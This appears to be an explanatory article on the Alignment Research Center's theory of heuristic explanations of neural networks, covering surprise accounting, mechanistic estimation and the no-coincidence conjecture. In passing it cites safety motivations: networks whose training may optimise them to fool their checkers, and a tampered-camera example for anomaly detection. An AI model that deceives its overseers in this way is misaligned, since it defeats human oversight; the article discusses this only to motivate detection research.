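# Does every neural network behaviour have a heuristic explanation that can be found?

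## What would it mean to explain a network's behaviour heuristically?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, in many small steps, to improve the network's performance on examples, and nobody writes down why the final weights work. Engineers therefore learn what a network does mostly by running it. They pick the weights that do well on training examples, then measure the result on fresh ones. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that this practice gives poor estimates of rare failures, is a weak guide to behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, and seldom reveals that a network has given an answer for an unexpected reason.

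The three authors wrote that paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. (The ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks, is a different organization. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, was once ARC's evaluations team.) ARC's stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and it describes its current work as theoretical research on formal explanations of what neural networks do. ARC drops an algorithm as soon as it can describe a plausible way the algorithm would eventually fail, even if that failure has never happened in practice. That is why ARC asks whether *every* behaviour has an explanation, when most researchers would settle for explaining many.

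The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects an algorithm, rather than a person, to read these explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* makes the working assumption that networks contain mathematical structures far too complex for a person to follow, so an explanation might be as long as the network and just as opaque. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis written mostly at ARC, similarly argues that nobody needs an intuitive grasp of any part of the network if the method deals only in formal quantities and estimates.

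The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has two uses in mind for heuristic explanations. First, a program could use an explanation to estimate how often a network will fail catastrophically, even when nobody has found an input that triggers the failure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* covers this use. Second, a program could use an explanation to flag outputs that look normal but arise for an unusual reason. In the running example from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a network predicts that a diamond will still appear on a vault's cameras, but only because a thief will have tampered with them.

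### The presumption of independence

ARC's idea of explanation builds on a habit of number theorists and physicists. When they know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how the two relate, they estimate the average of the product by multiplying the separate averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it. For two events, it means estimating the chance that both happen as the product of their separate chances.

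The main example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved it. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N, and so is the number two above it. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate, so we presume that the two events are independent and multiply their probabilities to get 1/ln²N. We then expect about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of each other, the conjecture gets a probability of 1.

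A probability of 1 from this argument doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true. The same steps applied to pairs of the form x and x+1 also yield about N/ln²N prime pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The probability accounts for chance variation. Between 10,000 and 10,100, for instance, the argument predicts about one twin prime pair, and finding none or two would be unsurprising. But the probability doesn't account for a connection that everyone has overlooked. When somebody notices such a connection, the estimate has to change. Reasoning that is open to revision in this way is called defeasible.

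For twin primes, the known connections change the estimate far less. If x is an odd prime, then x+2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But given that 3 does not divide x, the chance that 3 divides x+2 rises from a third to a half, which makes x+2 less likely to be prime. Larger primes have smaller effects of the same sort. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The corrected figure appears to agree with actual counts, although without a proof nobody can rule out another connection that would overturn it.

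First guesses of this kind can also be badly wrong. Wu estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids by treating the 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) as independent, and gets 0.00003. Starting instead from grids whose boxes are already correct raises the estimate to 15,218. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Both guesses are still legitimate uses of the method, because it offers only a best guess from the structure that someone has noticed so far. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether anyone has noticed the structure that matters.

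### Proofs, interpretations and heuristic explanations

A heuristic explanation applies this style of argument to a network. It is a formal argument that identifies structure in the network and assumes there is none beyond what has been identified. Given that structure and assumption, the argument makes the behaviour unsurprising without proving that it holds.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC gave up on proof as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to cover every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have no bearing on the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound, which loosens the final guarantee. The more general difficulty behind this is that it is very hard to prove that something *lacks* structure.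 For example, mathematicians expect the digit 0 to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π because the digits behave as if random, but they cannot prove it. A heuristic explanation may use this kind of informal reason.

Christiano and colleagues contrast two programs. A proof verifier takes a statement and a candidate proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and any number of arguments, possibly none, and always returns a probability. It has to accept several arguments at once because no single one is conclusive. If Alice finds a reason to believe the statement and Bob finds a reason to doubt it, the estimate should reflect both.

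Because of this flexibility, a valid heuristic argument can move an estimate away from the truth, which a valid proof never does. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nothing more is known about them. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the best guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a sound argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who selects arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed, so it matters where the arguments come from, unlike with a proof.

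Heuristic explanation is closer to human-readable interpretation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that a person can understand, and they constantly rely on the presumption of independence without naming it. In one well-known image network, an "early curve detector" neuron feeds a "late curve detector". Researchers haven't ruled out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal, but they reasonably assume there is none until somebody finds one. ARC wants to keep this tolerance for uncertainty without requiring that a person can understand the explanation. A machine could check a formal heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the conclusion would stay open to revision, like an interpretation.

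There are many clear examples of heuristic explanations, but there is no agreed definition or complete formal version yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and they knew of no estimator with all six. The most developed candidate in their paper lacks one of these properties, respect for proofs, because it can return a negative estimate for the average of a squared quantity, even though a square is never negative.

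### Surprise accounting

Even without a definition, ARC needs some way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Its proposal is surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands on the side someone called in advance carries one bit. The formula has two terms:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

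The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, places where something worked out for no stated reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. A vague explanation does badly on the second term, and an elaborate one tailored to the facts does badly on the first.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that handle only TRUE and FALSE. The same eight inputs feed both the top and bottom halves of the circuit. Each half is a tree of seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among the connections, and a final gate combines the two halves. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs.

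Eight inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. A table listing all the outputs would remove that surprise but take 256 bits to write down, so the total would be the same.

A poor explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times in four, so each output now carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and all 256 together carry about 106.25. The total falls to 107.25 bits, less than half of what it was. But most of the behaviour is still unexplained, because a gate that gives TRUE three times in four should have produced about 64 FALSEs.

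In the leftmost layer, wherever one half of the circuit has a NOT gate, the other half has none, and in every later layer the halves match. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding connections. The two signals reaching the last gate are therefore slightly anticorrelated, at −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. This gain almost exactly offsets the extra bits, so the total barely changes.

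The bottom half also has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa, which takes 7 more bits to state. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating a combination of ANDs and ORs, the bottom half then always computes the opposite of the top half. An OR gate joins the two halves, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
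|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

To decide when to stop searching for explanations, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. They match in this circuit. Its designer drew the top half at random, built the bottom half as its negation and joined the two with an OR, so barring a fluke, the circuit has no other structure to find.

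The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but that need not be true in other cases. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input beyond recognition, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would not expect to do better than to treat the output as random. If a network has simply memorised some facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many details missing. Counting free choices, for example, is easy in a circuit with fifteen AND and OR gates but much harder in a network with billions of weights.

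### Mechanistic estimation against sampling

If no human reads an explanation, it has to be useful to a machine, and ARC cares most about using explanations to estimate averages. The standard way to estimate a network's average behaviour is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. A mechanistic estimator instead derives the average from the weights, and doesn't rely on unseen inputs resembling seen ones.

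Christiano and colleagues illustrate the deductive approach with a three-input circuit in which two AND gates feed a final XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An estimator that presumes independence at every gate calculates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and that the final gate does so with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, a little under a half. The true probability is a quarter, because the AND gates share an input and so tend to agree. An estimator that tracks the correlation between them can correct the error, but a large network has far too many correlations to track them all, so someone has to point out which ones matter. ARC calls this guidance advice, written π, and an explanation is given to the estimator in this form.

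The difference from sampling is clearest in an example from the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a function takes n bits, so it has 2ⁿ possible inputs. A simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0, and no further advice is available. Someone then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling estimates the average as 1, tacitly assuming that the checked inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ. Each checked input contributes 1, and the other 2ⁿ − 100 stay at their default of 0 because no structural reason links them to the checked ones. With n = 30, the estimate is less than one ten-millionth.

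If the function does return 1 on every input, this answer is absurd and the sampler is right, as ARC accepts. ARC holds that such a function has a short explanation, and that a mechanistic estimator should return 1 only once it receives that explanation. The approach therefore depends heavily on having such explanations, since without them a mechanistic estimator of this kind just discards good evidence.

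Sampling and mechanistic estimation can both use random numbers, but only sampling may extrapolate from the cases it checks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of averaging the Liouville function over all numbers up to 2³⁰. The function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Both methods may add up its values at m randomly chosen numbers, but sampling then divides the sum by m, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by 2³⁰. The restriction on extrapolating also applies inside a network. If two neurons fire together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they do so on others. The account acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and has mostly set aside the flagging of unusual reasons while it works on estimation.

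Why would anyone accept such a handicap? Part of the answer is distrust. Training has optimised the weights heavily to look good to the people doing the checking, and possibly to fool them, so good behaviour on the checked inputs is weak evidence about the rest. The other part is that sampling cannot see rare events. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. An estimator whose advice describes the three conditions can measure each one separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply. (This is a hybrid, with sampling inside a structural argument; an explanation of each condition could reduce the cost further.)

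This advantage has been shown for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Instead of running the networks on inputs, they passed summary statistics of the units' activity, such as means and covariances, from one layer to the next. Their estimates beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, untrained networks are the easy case, because nobody has optimised their weights for anything and the estimator needs no advice.

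### Three claims

The hope that every network behaviour has a heuristic explanation that can be found is really three claims, and they need different arguments.

One claim is that for anything a network does beyond what chance would predict, there exists a heuristic argument that explains it by making it unsurprising. ARC bases this on a version of the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal claim that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

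The explanation must also be short, meaning roughly no longer than the network's own list of weights. Without such a limit, the claim that every behaviour has an explanation would be nearly empty, because a table of every output would account for any behaviour. For inputs of realistic length, no computer could hold that table. ARC's matching sampling principle is the semi-formal claim that, given suitable advice that is short in this sense, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

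The remaining claim is that someone can find the explanation with a practical amount of compute, which for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) means about as much as training the network took. ARC has long treated this as a separate problem from saying what an explanation is. In late 2022 it called the search quite difficult and thought there was a good chance that neither its own plan nor any other would work.

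An objection to one claim may not apply to the others. If someone builds a circuit around a secret key, a short explanation exists because it can include the key, but finding it may take impractically long. If a network has memorised a billion unrelated facts, its explanation may be easy to extract but still have a billion entries. Finding an explanation quickly, however, also shows that it exists and is no longer than the search had time to write down. Proving that the search is infeasible doesn't settle whether an explanation exists.

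## Why expect every surprising behaviour to have an explanation?

ARC took its first claim, that explanations exist, from an observation about mathematicians rather than from studying neural networks. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, notes that they hold strong opinions about statements nobody has proved. Most are extremely confident that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, and quietly confident of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly primes become less frequent among larger numbers. Since each of these statements is already either true or false, Gowers interprets a mathematician's degree of confidence in terms of reasons. Mathematicians who doubt a surprising statement doubt that there is any reason for it to hold. This interpretation assumes that surprising statements are true only when there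 is a reason for them, which is the no-coincidence principle ARC relies on.

Mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits, whatever its length, appears as often as it would in random digits. They have not proved this, and cannot even rule out that all the digits from some point on are 0 or 1. Gowers believes it anyway. He argues that if some digit were too common, there would have to be a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would have produced a clear bias within the first million digits. No such bias appears in the first 62.8 trillion.

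The second step is the weaker one, as Gowers admits. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, so anyone who calculated only twelve decimal places would wrongly take it for a whole number. It is so close to one because it is the sum of a series that begins with the whole numbers 640320³ and 744 and continues with extremely small terms. The example is a reason not to trust a pattern too soon, but it is also another outrageous coincidence that has an explanation.

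ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias. Odd primes leave a remainder of either 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Those with remainder 3 are usually more numerous, although one would expect the two kinds to be equally common apart from random fluctuations. Below 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. The count that theory predicts to be balanced also includes the squares of primes, at half weight. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so there have to be slightly fewer primes with remainder 1 to compensate. Mathematicians find this explanation convincing, although they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

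The evidence for the principle is therefore a long record of cases and what Gowers calls his mathematical experience. No theorem supports it. Gowers also restricts it to *natural* statements, because anyone can construct a formula that fits the known data without there being any reason to expect it to keep fitting. Roughly, the fewer arbitrary constants a statement needs, the more natural it is. This restriction is a problem for ARC, because a statement about a particular network contains billions of arbitrary constants, the network's weights. ARC needs a version of the principle that also covers objects that aren't natural.

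### The conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives such a version for reversible circuits. Every gate in a reversible circuit turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit can be run backwards. The paper's circuits take and return 3n bits. Its outrageous coincidence, called property P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

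P is very unlikely to hold by chance. When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ of its inputs (just over a million) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number that do is 1,024. P holds only if none do, which has a probability of (1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰), or about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. For general n, the probability is about e^(−2ⁿ).

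This calculation assumes that a random reversible circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all possible inputs. This is a standard conjecture, and ARC cites Gay and colleagues (2025) for earlier work on such circuits. ARC suggests using n² layers of n gates, with the wires shuffled at random between layers. Each gate takes three wires and applies one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

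Even a probability as small as e⁻¹⁰²⁴ is weak evidence until one compares it with the number of circuits. At n = 10 the recipe allows about 2²⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and e⁻¹⁰²⁴ is about 2⁻¹⁴⁷⁷, so a vast number of them would still have P by chance alone. At n = 20 the probability is below 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but there are only about 2²³¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits. From n = 20 on, one would not expect even one circuit to have P by chance. This comparison serves the same purpose as naturalness does for Gowers, because it allows for all the arbitrary choices that went into the circuit.

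Large circuits with property P do exist. The simplest is 3n NOT gates side by side, which turn an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. Eric Neyman of ARC guesses that the total share of circuits with P is exponentially small but still far larger than e^(−2ⁿ). If he is right, nearly every large circuit with P has it because of how the circuit is built.

ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, which it formulated in 2023, holds that one can always put this construction into words. It states that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π (unrelated to the number), runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

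- For every C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The Alignment Research Center thinks a much tighter limit probably holds too, with advice only slightly longer than the circuit.

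V resembles a proof checker, but it is allowed to make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different cases now matter, and each violates P with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has P. There may be no way to distinguish those circuits from the rest. V should then accept any circuit of this kind just because its first n bits are unchanged, and it will be wrong about most of these circuits. The conjecture permits this because such circuits are very rare among random ones.

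### Two earlier versions, and one about triangles

ARC tried simpler statements before this one. The first concerned circuits that take n bits and return a single bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. That version failed for two reasons. First, ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. If they are deep enough, most of them return the same answer for every input, so a constant output isn't surprising. Second, V could succeed without any advice, by running the circuit on a modest number of random inputs and accepting if it got 1 every time, so the conjecture could hold even if the coincidence had no explanation.

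In the second version, circuits took 2n bits and returned n, and the coincidence was that the output was never all zeros. This dealt with the sampling problem, because when n is 100, a typical scrambling circuit returns all zeros about once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, so nobody could tell by testing whether it ever does. But ordinary random circuits still gave nearly constant outputs. Reversible circuits cannot do this, because different inputs always give different outputs. The Alignment Research Center would also revise the final wording if someone found a clever sampling method that satisfied it.

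Before turning to circuits, ARC studied triangles in random graphs, where it could settle the question. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1/100. The expected number of triangles is a million, give or take a few thousand. A graph with 50 million would be an outrageous coincidence, so improbable that we would not expect even one among all the graphs that could be drawn on these points. V may run only for about as long as it takes to read the list of lines, which is too short to count all the triangles. The question is whether any advice would help it.

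Such advice exists, and it is very short. If 50 million triangles share the 10,000 points of one group, some point in that group belongs to at least 5,000 of them, whereas a typical point in a random graph belongs to about 100. The advice names that point, and V checks it. Random graphs almost never have such a point, so V almost never accepts them by mistake. ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that the principle is true here in general, and that Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are computed from a table of numbers and are extremely hard to calculate exactly. ARC found this only slightly reassuring, because an excess of triangles has to be concentrated at some point, and naming that point is enough. Circuits can have P for far more varied reasons, so ARC moved on to them.

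### What the 99% does

According to Neyman, who did his doctorate in theoretical computer science, many researchers in that field think the conjecture is false because it comes close to a claim they firmly disbelieve.

A yes-or-no question is in NP if a "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, and in coNP if a "no" answer does. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, because one input that ends in n zeros and gives an output that ends in n zeros proves that it doesn't. It is also as hard as any question in coNP. To show this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts with the question of whether any input makes an arbitrary circuit return 1. ARC uses that circuit to build a reversible one on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit changes nothing if the original returns 1 on x, and otherwise flips every bit of z, so it has property P exactly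 when no input makes the original return 1.

If V never accepted a circuit without P, its advice strings would be proper certificates for a "yes". Every coNP question translates into one about P, so all coNP questions would have short certificates for both answers, and NP would equal coNP. Gowers calls that an extraordinary consequence. ARC's conjecture avoids it by allowing V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits.

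The 99% figure has no special meaning. Neyman calls it a lazy way to state something bold without working out how the tolerated error affects the advice and running time V needs. He suspects that V could be right about all but an exponentially small share of circuits, or about any share 1 − ε, with more advice or running time as ε shrinks. These requirements cannot grow too slowly, though. If they grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), one could make ε small enough to eliminate every mistaken acceptance, because there are only exponentially many circuits. V would then make no errors while its advice and running time stayed polynomial, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman thinks it unlikely that anyone will show this easily.

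The same connection makes the conjecture very hard to refute. If NP equals coNP, an error-free V exists and the conjecture is true, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ. That would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. (The P there is a class of easy problems, unrelated to the property P.) A critic also can't just produce large circuits that have P and no explanation, because a short proof that they have P would serve as advice. As Neyman puts it, a refutation would have to show that every V misses some circuit, without exhibiting the circuit.

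The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by sheer luck. ARC does think that finding a particular V that would probably work is realistic. The conjecture still appears to be open, and ARC has not worked on it directly for some time.

The existing evidence comes from small cases. ARC experimented with small reversible circuits that have P, and Neyman reports that the structure responsible was obvious at a glance. This is encouraging, but it hardly tests the argument, which has force only when n is large. At n = 3, roughly one thoroughly scrambled circuit in 10,000 would have P by chance alone. Neyman accepts that large circuits might be different. The experiments add little to his main reason for expecting otherwise, which is the intuition he shares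 with Gowers.

The conjecture could also be true in a way that wouldn't help ARC. Suppose every circuit with P could be written in a form eight bits shorter than usual, from which a fast program could restore it. This shorter form could serve as the advice, and V would only have to unpack it and compare the result with the circuit. Fewer than 1% of circuits can be shortened this much, because there are too few short strings, so both conditions would hold. But the advice would show only that the circuit is slightly unusual, not why it has P. ARC concedes that its formal statement is weaker than what it believes, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

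### From circuits to a transformer's loss

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain why a trained network has a far lower loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, than a network with random weights. ARC treats this difference as surprising and expects some structure in the weights to account for it. This expectation follows from the general principle that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The circuit conjecture is meant to make that principle precise enough to argue about.

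A reader of ARC's post sketched what the corresponding statement might look like for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The sketch uses a fixed computer program that generates random text with some regularity in it. A transformer has the relevant property if its average loss is low when it predicts this text. The sketch conjectures that there is a V that accepts every transformer with this property when given the right polynomial-length advice for that transformer, but rejects 99% of random transformers whatever advice it is given.

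This version seems open to the same trick as ARC's first attempt, because sampling measures average loss well. The reader argued in its defence that no small set of texts can refute a claim about an average. That is true of a fixed set, since a good transformer might happen to do badly on it, but the advice could specify a different set, and an untrained transformer would do badly on practically all of them. A useful version would have to rule out verifiers that merely test the network, and the circuit conjecture does this by using a property that testing cannot detect.

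The circuit statement is also far from the claim ARC needs in other ways. P concerns every input, whereas low loss concerns an average over data from outside the network. "Polynomial" is also a generous limit. For a network with a trillion weights, it would allow an explanation with a trillion times a trillion entries, which nobody could store, so only the tighter limit would be of practical use. A proof of the conjecture would support the claim that explanations exist and lend some support to the claim that they are short, but it would not show how to find the advice or how much computation the search would take.

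A refutation would matter more. ARC has said that it might then lose faith in the idea that networks are explainable in its sense and turn to other research, unless the refutation merely exploited a slip in the wording.

### Hard cases from mathematics

If the principle holds for circuits of every kind, it should also hold for famous theorems, which people have had centuries to explain. Researchers at ARC examined many theorems and conjectures, and for nearly all of them found a heuristic explanation that seemed hardly more complicated than the statement itself. One former staff member remained unconvinced by three cases.

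Two of the three are proven theorems. The Basel problem is to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is π²/6. By Jacobi's four-square theorem, the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares is eight times the sum of its divisors that are not multiples of 4. The proofs show that there are reasons for these facts, but it is unclear whether the simplest reason is as short as the statement, and nobody can measure that without a formal language for heuristic explanations. These cases are therefore possible counterexamples to the claim that explanations are short.

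The Hadamard conjecture is more serious. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers found no simple argument for it, and the presumption of independence suggests that it is false. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. Two random rows of that length agree in exactly half of their places about 8% of the time, and all 4,950 pairs of rows would have to do so, which has a probability of around 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ if the pairs are independent. By this estimate no such table should exist, but one does because there is an algebraic recipe for it, which is the kind of reason the principle calls for. However, the known recipes don't cover every multiple of four, so ARC is committed to saying that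 the conjecture is either false, or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed. The former staff member called this an awkward belief to base an AI safety plan on.

The conjecture is awkward for the principle, but it isn't a counterexample, since nobody knows whether it is true. It does meet Gowers's criteria, because the statement is natural, the coincidence would be outrageous, and specialists have searched hard for a reason. A proof too long and irregular to yield any short explanation would be strong evidence against the principle, while a single new recipe that covered every size would be evidence for it.

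Random logical formulas show that a fact with no short proof can still have a one-line heuristic explanation. Take 100 true-or-false variables and impose 1,000 random conditions on them, each of which rules out an eighth of all the ways to set the variables. Almost certainly no setting meets all the conditions, but a proof of this in the standard proof systems usually has to be exponentially long. The heuristic explanation is that there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings and each survives with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the expected number of survivors is about 2⁻⁹³. Since chance predicts the result, these formulas are not a counterexample to the principle, which requires an explanation only for results that chance does not predict.

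### The objection from incompleteness

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If some truths have no proof, how can every surprising fact have a reason? *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a researcher who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, presses this point. Imagine a circuit that tests instances of the Riemann hypothesis and returns 0 unless it finds an exception. If the hypothesis is true, the circuit always returns 0, and a full explanation of this would have to include the truth of the hypothesis. There are unprovable truths of the same general form, and one could build a circuit around any of them. The essay concludes that some of the reasons will always remain mysterious, and that a sufficiently ambitious version of "everything happens for a reason" is bound to fail. (It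 makes a related point about circuits whose explanation depends on a secret key.)

The author nevertheless wrote the essay to withdraw an earlier, broader criticism. During the work trial, ARC's plan to merge logical proof and statistical estimation in one formal language had seemed confused to the author. The two seemed to be separate subjects that both happen to favour simple patterns, much as cats' coats follow statistical laws without there being a joint theory of statistics and cats. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed the author's mind. The no-coincidence principle provides a task that needs both subjects. A list of the reasons why a circuit might always return 0 has to include logical ones, such as a true theorem that the circuit depends on, and statistical ones, such as an output bit that depends on only three input bits and so has a fair chance of never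 changing. The author still expects that no fully general version of the principle will hold, but now considers the search for a limited one a real research problem, since mathematicians still prove useful theorems despite incompleteness.

A comment on the essay adds that an explanation should identify why a property holds in the particular circuit being studied. The same property can hold for different reasons in different circuits, just as a theorem can have several proofs. A purely statistical account that averages over all circuits with the property would blend these reasons together.

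Gödel's theorem is a weaker objection to the circuit conjecture than to the slogan, because the theorem limits proofs and V doesn't require a proof. Most mathematicians accept heuristic reasons for the twin prime conjecture, and those reasons would be just as good if the conjecture turned out to be unprovable. V could also accept a circuit that methodically tests a mathematical hypothesis just because its organisation looks nothing like a random circuit's, without deciding whether the hypothesis is true. V would then also accept a similar circuit built around a false hypothesis, but the 99% clause allows this because both kinds of circuit are so rare.

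That leniency is a problem when the explanation is needed for a task, such as estimating how often a network fails. An estimator cannot ignore an undecided hypothesis if the network's good behaviour depends on it. The best it could do is assign the hypothesis a probability and carry the uncertainty into its estimate. ARC could accept this, because it requires only a best guess from an estimator.

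## Can a behaviour hold for no reason at all?

Ordinary computations are a much more common source of facts without reasons than unprovable truths are. Many computations scramble their input so thoroughly that their outputs look like coin flips. A long run of coin flips nearly always contains slightly more of one side than the other, and the only way to find out which is to count. If trained networks contain such computations, some of their behaviour has no explanation shorter than running the computations themselves.

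ARC accepts that a behaviour can hold for no reason. It divides a computation into structure, which advice to an estimator can describe, and residue, the random-looking remainder that the estimator can only compute case by case. This division is easy to apply to an unselected circuit, but harder when training has selected the circuit for its results.

### A circuit that is slightly off balance

ARC's example is a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns a single bit. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for its average output, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that can be detected with about 10,000 random samples. If the outputs for all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent fair coin flips, their average would typically lie within 10⁻¹⁵ of 0.5, so a gap of 0.01 needs an explanation.

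One possible explanation is that only ten of the input bits matter. The circuit may ignore the other 90, or their effects may cancel for some complicated reason. Either way, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct cases. In 1,024 coin flips, we expect 512 heads, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 16. The circuit returns 1 for 502 of the cases, ten fewer than expected. Slightly more than half of all random functions on ten bits miss an even split by at least that much, so the 49% is unsurprising once someone has pointed out the ten bits.

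The advice should therefore identify the ten bits, which takes about 44 bits of description, and leave out the 49%. The estimator runs the circuit once for each of the 1,024 cases and gets the exact average. A sampler with the same number of runs has a typical error of 0.016, too large to tell 0.49 from 0.5.

If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 cases and counts each of the others as a half. Its typical error is then 0.011, against 0.022 for sampling. This is the budget at which it has the smallest advantage, and cases like it are why ARC aims in general only to match sampling. (A formal proof could not count the unchecked cases as halves. It would have to allow for the worst, which is one way that residue loosens proofs about networks.)

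### Selection for luck

Counting each unchecked case as a half is reasonable only if the circuit was not chosen for its average. Suppose training draws 2²⁰ random functions on ten bits, about a million of them, and keeps the one that returns 1 most often. That function will return 1 on about 589 of the 1,024 inputs, an average of 0.575, which is about 4.8 standard deviations above an even split.

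A single random function does this well about once in a million draws, so the result carries about 20 bits of surprise. Picking one function out of 2²⁰ also takes 20 bits, so by ARC's rule for surprise accounting, the search explains all of the surprise.

ARC makes the same allowance for selection in the no-coincidence principle. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of holding, about ten will hold by chance, and ARC does not expect a reason for them. If the same million draws had produced an average of 0.65, the surprise would have been about 70 bits, roughly 50 more than the search could account for. One would then suspect that the functions were not random.

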